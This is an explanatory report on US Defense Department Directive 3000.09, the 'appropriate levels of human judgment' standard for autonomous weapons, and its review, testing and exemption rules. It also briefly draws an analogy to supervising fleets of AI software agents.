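# "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in US autonomous weapons policy, and what it implies for supervising fleets of AI agents

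## What the directive covers and what its terms mean

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no human help. Its central sentence, paragraph 1.2.a of *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that such weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording dates from 2012, and people still mistake it for something stricter. It does not require informed human control over each individual attack, as the strict form of a rival standard, meaningful human control, does. Someone who runs many AI software agents at once (programs that carry out tasks on their own) has a similar choice between approving every action and deciding beforehand what the agents may do, then letting them work.

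The directive never uses the phrase "human in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each use of force. Horowitz, the political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the text for 2023, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the omission was intentional. The directive also does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, though some types must pass an extra review by senior officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) likewise says there is no ban, contradicting "a number of news reports". Horowitz recalls that before the rewrite many Pentagon insiders believed the policy prohibited autonomous weapons, and senior leaders still sometimes cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. For nuclear weapons, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review does commit the United States to a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's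 decision to start or end their use.

The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate." A 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls it "a flexible term" and says the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The research service takes "human judgment" to mean involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which need not include manual control of it. Because "appropriate" is flexible, nobody can tell from the requirement's wording alone whether a weapon complies. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) attributes much of the public confusion to the missing definition, though it finds "meaningful human control" just as ambiguous.

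### The three kinds of weapon

The glossary sorts weapons by what they can or may do once someone has activated them.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a fire-and-forget missile, for example, the pilot picks the enemy aircraft and launches, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way. Even if the pilot cannot call it back, the missile still counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target.

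Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Such weapons predate the current interest in AI. Israel's Harpy drone has been in service since the early 1990s. Its crew decides to launch it, and the drone then finds and destroys enemy radar emitters on its own. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

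An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets its operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft at close range, works this way in its automatic mode. The glossary classes supervised weapons as autonomous, though commentators often present them as a category between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Being able to halt a weapon gives operators much less control than approving each engagement, because the weapon fires unless somebody stops it, and the definition allows for some damage before anybody does.

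The directive refers throughout to "unintended engagements," meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. These include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit. The directive's stated purpose is to minimize failures that could lead to such engagements. "Minimize" here means reducing them to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission, and the glossary expressly excludes minimizing them by never firing.

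### Who selects the target

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. Under the Department of Defense's glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon may, on its own, find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and home in on them, as long as the operator decides which targets or specific groups of targets to engage. A new drone with extensive machine vision can therefore be semi-autonomous, while the Harpy, a design more than thirty years old, is autonomous.

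The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. Because the first definition depends on capability and the second on intention, the same machine can fall into either category depending on how a unit uses it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can execute a whole mission cycle on its own. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on whether to engage, and a drone used that way is semi-autonomous in practice.

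The 2023 text narrows this apparent loophole. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to operate autonomously. In the line-by-line commentary *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, cites the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air-defense systems as weapons whose modes vary in autonomy.

The definition of "specific target group" also matters, because an operator who could "select" every tank of a certain model would have little control over which tanks were attacked. The 2012 version left the term undefined. The 2023 glossary limits it to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes and particular models. Scharre calls this the most significant clarification in the whole document. Hard cases remain, such as a hypothetical from Just Security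 in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether an operator has still selected the individual tanks that the swarm then hunts down.

Homing munitions that lock on after launch are harder still to classify. The glossary counts them as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, has only the selected targets in view. The operator's control over what the missile hits is therefore partly a matter of probability. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to look for its target after launch and cannot be recalled. He thinks it differs from today's missiles in having a smarter seeker, but that seems to understate the difference. If the seeker chooses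 among aircraft that no operator selected, the missile is autonomous under the directive's definition, even if the hardware has barely changed.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, draws on such cases to argue that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. That is probably right as a description of the technology. But a policy that sends some weapons to senior officials and not others needs a yes-or-no test, and the directive bases that test on target selection.

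### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Much of the public debate uses different terms from the directive's. A human in the loop approves each act. A human on the loop watches the system and can stop it. A human in command decides whether to use the system at all and sets its operating limits, which are the bounds of time, place, target or task within which it may act without further approval.

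The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised ones, and "human out of the loop" to fully autonomous ones. These terms are only approximate, because an operator "in the loop" can select a formation of tanks as a group of targets without approving each shot separately, and a commander still decides to send a weapon that runs with the human "out of the loop".

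The Phalanx gun can move between these arrangements. As Horowitz describes it, a person normally controls the gun directly. When more threats come in than a person can track and engage, the operator switches it to automatic, and it engages them faster than any human could. In both modes, a commander has authorized the gun to protect the ship. Horowitz finds human judgment in that authorization and in the operator's decision to switch modes, although nobody judges each missile individually in automatic mode.

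The directive requires, at minimum, a human in command. The Pentagon doesn't use that label, but it fits Horowitz's account, in which an accountable person makes an informed decision before the use of force. Keeping a person in or on the loop is one way to meet the standard, and for some weapons it may be the only acceptable way. For example, he expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight and a narrow mission, because ground combat involves so many different circumstances and targets. But he can imagine a commander authorizing a mission against enemy bombers in an active war zone and autonomous aircraft doing the rest. He would drop the "loop" language because he thinks it implies continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack.

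### From 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on November 21, 2012. Horowitz calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons, while *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) describes it as one of the first initiatives of its kind. An amendment in May 2017 updated only titles and references.

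Pentagon rules call for a review of each directive every ten years. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the present text on January 25, 2023. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, she cited "dramatic advances in technology". Horowitz also cites the war in Ukraine, where electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems, making weapons that work without a radio link more valuable.

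The reissued directive kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" unchanged. Scharre thought that changing it would have been very significant, because the phrase is central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Kahn judged that the reissue clarified the policy rather than substantially changing it. That is true of the core definitions, but slightly less so of the details. Testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons work as expected, where the 2012 text said "ensure". The new version also drops a 2012 rule that forbade designing semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to pick new targets on their own after losing communications. A drone built to do that would presumably now count as having an autonomous mode.

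### What falls outside

The directive covers a weapon's life from design to use, and force of any kind, lethal or non-lethal. Paragraph 1.1.b then lists seven exclusions:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, whether or not they carry people
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser- or wire-guided ones
- mines
- unexploded explosive ordnance
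- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The last item is new in 2023, and it matters more as military staffs use more AI. Some militaries already use AI tools that identify targets and recommend them to commanders. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that these tools are not weapon systems, which would put them outside the directive even though they influence what weapons hit. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step military actions would belong. Civilian software agents are not weapons and the Pentagon does not field them, so any lessons from the directive apply to them only by analogy.

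The policy binds only the Department of Defense, including the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it leaves out the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones. Because the policy is internal, not a statute, an administration can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 defense authorization act requires the secretary to tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change and give the reasons.

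### The version in force

The January 2023 text is the latest version known to the public as of early December 2026. A revision is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. A client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), dates that order to June 5, so the deadline was September 3. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate*, published around the deadline, described the update as still to come. In mid-October, Horowitz and Kahn were still linking to the directive at its old address. The Pentagon could have signed a new version without yet posting it on its directives website, where a public version would normally appear.

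## Where the directive puts human judgment, from design to deployment

In the Department of Defense's directive, the sentence about "appropriate levels of human judgment" instructs the people who build weapons. Paragraph 1.2.b covers the people who authorize, direct or operate those weapons. They must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement (a military's orders on when its members may use force). The directive also requires testers, lawyers and senior officials to judge a weapon before any commander can use it in combat.

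### Design

The military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies are responsible for designing the weapons, and may support only those that are technically feasible, lawful and consistent with the directive.

Their most important task is probably to build in limits. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period, an area and any other relevant operating limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 text limited only time. Scharre (2023), in his line-by-line commentary *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, takes the added words to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He is right, but the directive sets no maximum. A weapon that searches for targets for ten hours over an area the size of Belgium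 is also bounded, so the officials who review it have to decide whether a commander could exercise any real judgment over what it would hit.

A weapon can get further input from its operator only while it has a radio link. If the enemy jams that link, the weapon can only end the engagement, so its engineers have to decide in advance whether that means flying home, disarming, or crashing somewhere empty. Their decision replaces the one the operator would have made at the time.

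The controls and displays must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. They must also give feedback on the system's status and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Otherwise, an operator may believe that a gun is waiting for a trigger pull when it is in automatic mode. The glossary's definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, alongside software errors, jamming and decoys. If a crew misreads a screen and the weapon hits the wrong aircraft, the failure is partly one of design, because the designers had a duty to make that mistake unlikely.

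A weapon may have a procedure for deactivating its functions and still be impossible to recall in flight. Among autonomous weapons, only operator-supervised ones must let someone halt an engagement. Weapons that use AI must also follow the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles of February 2020, which the directive restates. The "Governable" principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior, but it does not specify that a person must do this. A munition that shuts itself down when its sensor data stop making sense would arguably comply, though a strict reviewer might also want a switch that a person can operate.

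The directive also requires a weapon's safety features, controls and protection against tampering and hacking to suit the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or outside interference. The 2023 text added a requirement that "relevant personnel" be able to understand, audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Scharre connects this to deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that took off in 2012 and often produces systems whose behavior is hard to explain. The relevant personnel could be engineers or accident investigators, so the requirement does not guarantee that the operator will know why a weapon chose a particular target.

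### Testing

The Department of Defense requires verification and validation of a weapon's hardware and software. Verification checks whether engineers have built the weapon to its specification, and validation checks whether a weapon built that way does the job. The Department also requires developmental tests, which engineers use to find faults, and operational tests under realistic conditions.

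The tests have to provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries", so testing it against a passive target is not enough. If the weapon attacks radars, the team playing the enemy should switch its radars off, set out decoys that emit similar signals, and park next to civilian transmitters. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behavior, which nobody designed and which arises from how the weapon's parts interact. For weapons with AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the autonomy software on new data.

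The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing and the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre expects those thresholds to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon needs to be, which the directive itself does not specify. The director of operational test and evaluation, a Pentagon official outside the military services, oversees the standards for realistic trials. But the director evaluates only weapons under that office's oversight, and approves test plans only for major acquisition programs and others designated for oversight. For a smaller program, the service that wants the weapon may also be the main judge of whether it passed its tests.

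These testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department buys them. They also apply after the first operational tests. When engineers change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work. The directive describes a weapon's behavior as a set of operating states, such as searching, tracking and attacking, and a "state transition matrix", which records how the weapon can move between them. A new state needs its own tests. A change to the matrix, such as letting a munition go straight from searching to attacking, may require new operational tests of the whole system. This is sensible because the number of possible moves grows quickly, from twelve with four states to twenty with five.

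### Legal review

The services must have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to acquire or modify. The lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war. They assess the weapon and its intended uses, for example whether its users can direct it at military targets, but do not rule on individual strikes. If the weapon needs senior approval, the lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and a second review before fielding, both in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel.

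The department wants faster reviews for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. According to a release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a recent memorandum asks lawyers to finish their reviews generally within ten days of receiving the information they need. It also tells the services not to repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. These details may be out of date, because Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on November 10 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reissued what appears to be the same memorandum.

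### Senior review

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer, take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. If they do not approve, the directive's flow chart ends in an instruction not to develop or field the weapon.

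A service can build and try out early prototypes before any senior official has judged the idea, because the first review is due only before formal development. For major programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the department commits to engineering a product. For others, it begins after a preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. It includes prototypes, so a unit that took ten experimental drones to war would be fielding them. The directive requires both reviews if the department will develop and then field a weapon, which suggests that a weapon bought ready-made would need only the one before fielding.

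The officials have to verify different things each time:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes the capabilities that commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the limits that commanders and operators intend | No separate check |
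| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the concept for using the weapon account for risks to them | No separate check |
| Safety and security | The design minimizes failures | Safeguards and a monitoring regime are in place |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Training and interface | No separate check | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
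| AI principles | Plans exist to ensure consistency | Deployment and use will be consistent |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The first review mostly examines plans and the second mostly examines results. It is odd, then, that two of the most important checks are listed only for the first review: the limits on time and area, and the risks to people and objects that are not targets. The time and area limits probably come up again in the test results, since testing has to provide confidence that the weapon respects them. The second review doesn't explicitly check the risks to non-targets again, although the legal review should cover some of them. Scharre calls the check on those risks "an important addition" to the 2012 text, because much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing.

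He also points out that the first check covers human judgment in the "envisioned planning and employment processes" for the weapon. A weapon's safety and lawfulness depend partly on how a military uses it. The officials could reasonably approve a munition for use against ships far out at sea but refuse it for use in a harbor.

A working group prepares the reviews but does not decide them. Its members come from the offices of the under secretaries involved, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the testing director and four parts of the Joint Staff. They must be government employees or active-duty service members, so contractors cannot serve.

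### Weapons that skip the senior review

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles by intercepting sudden or massed attacks
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels
4. autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming

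The last three exemptions apply only if the weapon engages "materiel", the military's word for equipment. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets needs senior approval unless that requirement is waived. But Scharre's examples of permitted materiel targets include aircraft and vehicles, which often have people in them.

The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. Under the 2012 text, a supervised weapon had to be in the same place as the people it protected, so that someone could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Operators can now supervise it over a network. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new, and Scharre notes that it isn't limited to local defense against sudden or massed attacks. Read literally, it would let the Navy put a supervised gun on a robotic boat and have it engage a slowly approaching vessel without asking the three officials first, although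 the rules of engagement might still forbid the shot.

The directive leaves the initial decision about whether a weapon is exempt to the service that wants it. The service submits the weapon for review if it needs one, and the working group advises on borderline cases when a service asks. The 2012 version did not make this decision part of the acquisition process. The current version directs the acquisition under secretary to require a written determination for each exempt weapon, which "should" be made before development and again before fielding. This creates a record, but no provision assigns anyone outside the service to check it.

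An exempt weapon still has to meet the requirements for design, testing, legal review and training. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region such as the Indo-Pacific or a field such as cyber warfare, must also make sure that any use or modification the exemption doesn't cover gets specific approval first.

### New reviews and waivers

A modified version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Scharre calls this "a particularly consequential addition", since the 2012 text gave no such guidance on which changes mattered.

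Algorithms will be the hardest of these to police. A munition's image-recognition software may need retraining every few weeks as the enemy repaints and disguises its vehicles, and the directive calls for engineers to be able to reprogram it quickly. Requiring two rounds of senior review for every retraining would make quick reprogramming pointless, but if retraining never required review, small updates could add up to a weapon quite unlike the one the officials approved. The test is whether the changes "substantially differ" from the approved weapon, but the directive does not define the term. A sensible reading would compare each version with the last approved one, not just with the previous update.

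The trigger for a new senior review applies only to modified versions of a weapon. If the enemy invents a new decoy and the weapon stays the same, the duty to monitor and retest applies, but another senior review does not seem mandatory.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any one of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman. The 2012 text joined the officials who could ask with "and", while the new one uses "or", so they no longer need to agree. The directive does not define urgency or give waivers an expiry date. A waiver covers only the senior review. The testing rules and the service's own duty to obtain a legal review are in other parts of the text and still apply.

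Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, wrote that the revision seemed designed to ease these weapons into the US arsenal. The wider exemptions and the looser waiver support his view, but the geographic limits, the check on risks to non-targets and the triggers for new reviews count against it. Kahn's reading, that the revision mostly clarified existing policy, fits the review process well but the exemptions less well, because some weapons that once needed senior approval no longer do. More changes may follow regularly. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered the overdue update also requires a review every year.

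### Use in the field

Other people settle what a weapon can do before it reaches a commander, who then decides whether to use it at a particular time and place for a particular purpose. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawyers in Washington cannot make these judgments years in advance, because the answers depend on who is near the target and how much destroying it would help. A commander using an autonomous weapon has to make these judgments for a whole area and period of time, without knowing exactly which objects the weapon will attack.

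Commanders must also use the weapon in a way consistent with its design, testing, operator training and approval. A commander can presumably set tighter limits than the reviewers had in mind, but not looser ones. Under the AI principles, personnel remain responsible for the AI they use. No provision specifies which of these people is accountable for a strike on the wrong vehicle.

Training is supposed to inform the commander's judgment. The services must certify that operators have learned the weapon's capabilities and tactics. They must also review their training and doctrine periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the autonomy can and cannot do, including when an enemy interferes with it. Strangely, the certification requirement mentions only operators, even though the commander often makes the larger decision about where an autonomous weapon may search for targets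 and for how long.

Commanders increasingly make that decision using targeting tools that the directive doesn't cover. CSIS proposes treating the whole AI-enabled "kill chain" (the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike) as a weapon system. The testing and approval rules would then apply to the software that estimates where the enemy is, as well as to the munition sent to search there.

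After a weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. It is unclear how reliably the services will do this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of officials working on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The survey is only indirect evidence about compliance with the directive, because it asked about a 2021 memo on responsible AI and included projects other than weapons, some at an early stage. The directive also does not require a commander to stop using a weapon while testers retest it.

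### Three invented weapons

The flow chart turns the exemptions into yes-or-no questions. It can be applied to a missile that homes in on a ship its crew has chosen, a supervised gun that defends a base against rockets, and a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The munition searches a 20-by-10-kilometer area for 30 minutes for vehicles that carry radars, and it has no radio link after launch.

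| Question | Homing missile | Base-defense gun | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover it? | No | No | No |
| Is it only for semi-autonomous use? | Yes | No | No |
| Is it a supervised weapon that defends a staffed base or crewed platform against sudden or massed attacks by equipment? | – | Yes | No |
| Is it a supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment? | – | – | No |
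| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | – | – | No |
| Result | Ordinary acquisition process | Ordinary acquisition process | Senior review, twice |

The missile is semi-autonomous because the crew picks the ship, but the crew also has to use tactics that make the missile unlikely to find a different ship first. Suppose the ship is 150 kilometers away and the missile flies at 900 kilometers an hour. In the ten minutes before the missile arrives, a ship doing 30 knots can move about 9 kilometers in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 270 square kilometers. If the missile's seeker switches on only near the end of the flight, it might find a ferry first. If the manufacturer adds a mode in which the missile looks for another warship when it cannot find the first, that mode is autonomous and the missile needs senior review.

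The gun is autonomous because in automatic mode it chooses which rockets to shoot and when. It is exempt from senior review because an operator can stop it, it fires only at rockets, and it protects a base with people on it. The commander decides when to allow automatic mode and in which directions the gun may fire. The gun would lose the exemption if it fired back at the truck that launched the rockets, because that is not interception, or at the truck's crew, because that would also mean targeting people. It would also lose the exemption if it were moved to an unstaffed ammunition depot, although it could defend an uncrewed boat without senior review.

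The loitering munition fits none of the exemptions. The commander has chosen a type of vehicle, which the glossary does not accept as a specific target group, and the munition goes looking for targets instead of defending anything. Assuming that the department develops it from scratch and grants no waiver, people make these decisions before impact:

1. A military department decides that it wants a weapon to hunt radar vehicles, and works out how its forces would use it.
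2. Engineers choose which signals and shapes count as a target, how close a match the munition needs before it attacks, and what it does when the 30 minutes run out.
3. Lawyers complete a preliminary review.
4. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman approve formal development.
5. Testers choose the decoys, weather and civilian radars for the trials, and judge the results.
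6. Lawyers complete the legal review for fielding.
7. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment and the vice chairman approve fielding.
8. The service writes the tactics, trains the operators and certifies their training.
9. Senior commanders issue rules of engagement that permit this kind of attack.
10. The commander of the mission decides that enemy radar vehicles are probably in the box, sets its edges and the 30-minute period, and judges whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive.
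11. The operators enter the limits, check them and launch.

Only the last two decisions concern this particular launch. After it, no person decides:

- whether a given signal comes from an enemy radar vehicle or from something that resembles one
- which vehicle to attack if there are several
- whether civilians near that vehicle make the attack unlawful
- whether the vehicle's crew is trying to surrender
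- whether to call off the attack because friendly troops have entered the box or a ceasefire has begun

The munition's software settles the first two using criteria the engineers chose. Nothing accounts for the other three unless the engineers built in a check for them.

The commander's estimate of civilian harm also becomes less reliable during the flight. At 120 kilometers an hour, the munition flies 60 kilometers in half an hour, so a sensor that covers a strip 3.5 kilometers wide can sweep the 200-square-kilometer box about once. A bus at 60 kilometers an hour can drive the length of the box in 20 minutes, so it may be far away when the commander approves the attack and beside the radar when the munition dives. The commander therefore has to forecast traffic for the whole half hour. A five-minute search would make the forecast much easier, but the munition could then sweep only about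 a sixth of the box.

If the munition had a radio link and a way for an operator to halt the attack in time, it would count as operator-supervised. It would still need senior review because it searches for targets rather than defending something, but an operator who saw the bus in time could cancel the strike.

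## The case for judging the weapon and its use rather than each engagement

Once the loitering munition in the last example is in the air, nobody decides which vehicle it hits. US officials think people can still exercise enough judgment over that strike by choosing to build the weapon, approving it, and sending it to a particular place at a particular time for a reason. They have made this argument mostly in Geneva, where states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. Meier (2016) said in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, the US delegation's opening statement that year, that the relationship between people and weapons "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target."

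The fullest version of this case is a 2018 US working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. It treats the key issue as whether machines carry out what commanders and operators intend. The US argues that sensors and computers let people set "when, where, and how" to use force without steering the weapon the whole time. The Congressional Research Service usefully added "why" when it summarized the policy. Someone could type the first three into a console as settings, but the law of war requires a judgment about whether an attack is worth the expected harm to civilians, and nobody can make that judgment without knowing what the attack is for.

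Horowitz and CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works, hold much the same view. Horowitz sees human judgment in a commander's decision to let the Phalanx gun fire automatically. CNAS (2015) told an earlier Geneva meeting that machines are tools and that the laws of war bind the people who use them.

### Judgment without control

The US paper separates judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon, and concludes that control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself." An operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, if he only presses a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike. Automation can also help judgment by freeing the operator to think about the wider situation. Sometimes taking control away altogether helps. For example, the Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over a plane that is about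 to fly into the ground, then hands it back to the pilot.

The button example shows that control is not enough for judgment, but not that judgment is possible without control, since even a bored operator could refuse a strike. The collision system offers little support for that claim either, because pilots almost never want to hit the ground, and software that steers them away from it will rarely act against their wishes. It is much harder to program in advance whether a commander would want a particular truck destroyed when there is a bus beside it.

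*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) distinguishes three uses of autonomy: homing in on a target that a person has picked, helping a person decide what to strike, and selecting targets that the commander did not know about when activating the weapon. Only the last is seriously in dispute here. The US considers it lawful if the whole area is a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, because attacking anything inside is then much like shelling the place. It also considers it lawful if the commander means to attack a certain type of military object and the weapon identifies them reliably enough. The radar-hunting munition would have to meet the second condition, because a 200-square-kilometer area with a bus route through it could hardly count as a military objective.

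### Context

The word "appropriate" rests on the idea that another human decision would improve the result more for some weapons, targets and settings than for others. A rule strict enough for a crowded city would be needlessly strict for a ship in the open ocean. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example of a counter-drone system under heavy threat, which may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city.

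That seems right, but it is a reason to vary the standard, not to go without a minimum. Speed limits vary from road to road, and each road still has one. Many of the states that disagree with the US accept the point about context. According to the Lieber Institute, more than 70 states supported a binding standard in March 2026, worded either as "meaningful human control" or as "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts that in 2025 the US replied to Austria that no existing rule of treaty or customary law requires either. Brazil conceded that delegations understood the terms differently, but thought it was their job to clarify them.

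Human Rights Watch (2025) raises the different objection that weapons don't stay in the context that made them look safe. Supporters of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, used to argue that militaries could use them safely against tanks. The group warns that once a weapon exists, it is likely to spread or be misused. Senior review partly answers this, because the officials could approve a weapon for only one environment. That limit would restrain American commanders but not a foreign buyer, and the directive leaves sales abroad to the department's existing export procedures.

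### Speed

A missile flying at 300 meters a second covers the last three kilometers to a ship in ten seconds. If six arrive together, a person approving every shot has less than two seconds for each, and a delay could sink the ship. The United States points to the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot systems, which can hit incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner can. Requiring a person to approve each shot would defeat the purpose of these systems.

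The argument rests on the need for speed, but it also assumes that the weapon can identify its targets and that few harmless things look like them. Both assumptions are usually true of a gun that defends a ship against missiles skimming the waves. They were less true of the Patriot, which has shot down friendly aircraft by accident. The US concludes from studies of those accidents that operator error is often to blame and that better training could prevent such mistakes. That may be so, but if a defense works too fast for a person to approve its shots, the person also won't have time to catch many of its errors.

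Speed is also a poor argument for weapons that search. The radar-hunting munition flies for up to half an hour, which is enough time for a person to approve a target, but it has no radio link for getting that approval. The Congressional Research Service says the expected benefit of lethal autonomous weapons is that they can operate where communications are degraded or jammed. That is a reasonable argument for having them, but it is different from the need for speed that makes the Phalanx so easy to defend.

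The US position seems to allow for this. In its 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, the United States said that whether a combatant can lawfully rely on an autonomous function may depend on how urgent the situation is, how well the function is expected to perform, and what alternatives the combatant has. By that test, a commander with half an hour to spare has a weaker case for leaving the choice to a machine than one with ten seconds.

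### Accuracy

The US argues that automation can help weapons carry out a commander's intention, despite the common worry that autonomy takes decisions away from humans. It says that manually controlled weapons often fail to do what their operators want, whereas Hellfire and Javelin missiles home in on targets that a person has identified. A US paper of March 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, extends this argument from steering to automated "target identification, tracking, selection, and engagement". The US also expects better technology to give commanders more "tactical patience", meaning they can wait and gather information before they have to shoot. It fears that a ban would leave armies with "dumb" weapons that may put civilians at greater risk.

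The argument is strong for steering and weaker for selection. A munition's success at flying accurately to a chosen vehicle is little evidence that it can recognize which vehicles belong to the enemy. Suppose it recognizes 95 percent of enemy radar vehicles and mistakes only 1 percent of civilian vehicles for them. In a box with five radar vehicles and 500 civilian ones, it would accept about five of each as targets. If it is equally likely to come across any of these first, the chance that it dives on a civilian vehicle is about 50 percent. With the same weapon and only 20 civilian vehicles in the box, that chance falls to about 4 percent.

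In their 2020 paper, US officials say that commanders estimating civilian harm should consider how well the weapon selects targets, whether civilians are likely to be in the area while it operates, and how many real targets there are to find. Accuracy can therefore justify a particular weapon in a particular place, once somebody has good evidence of how it performs there, but it can't justify autonomous weapons in general.

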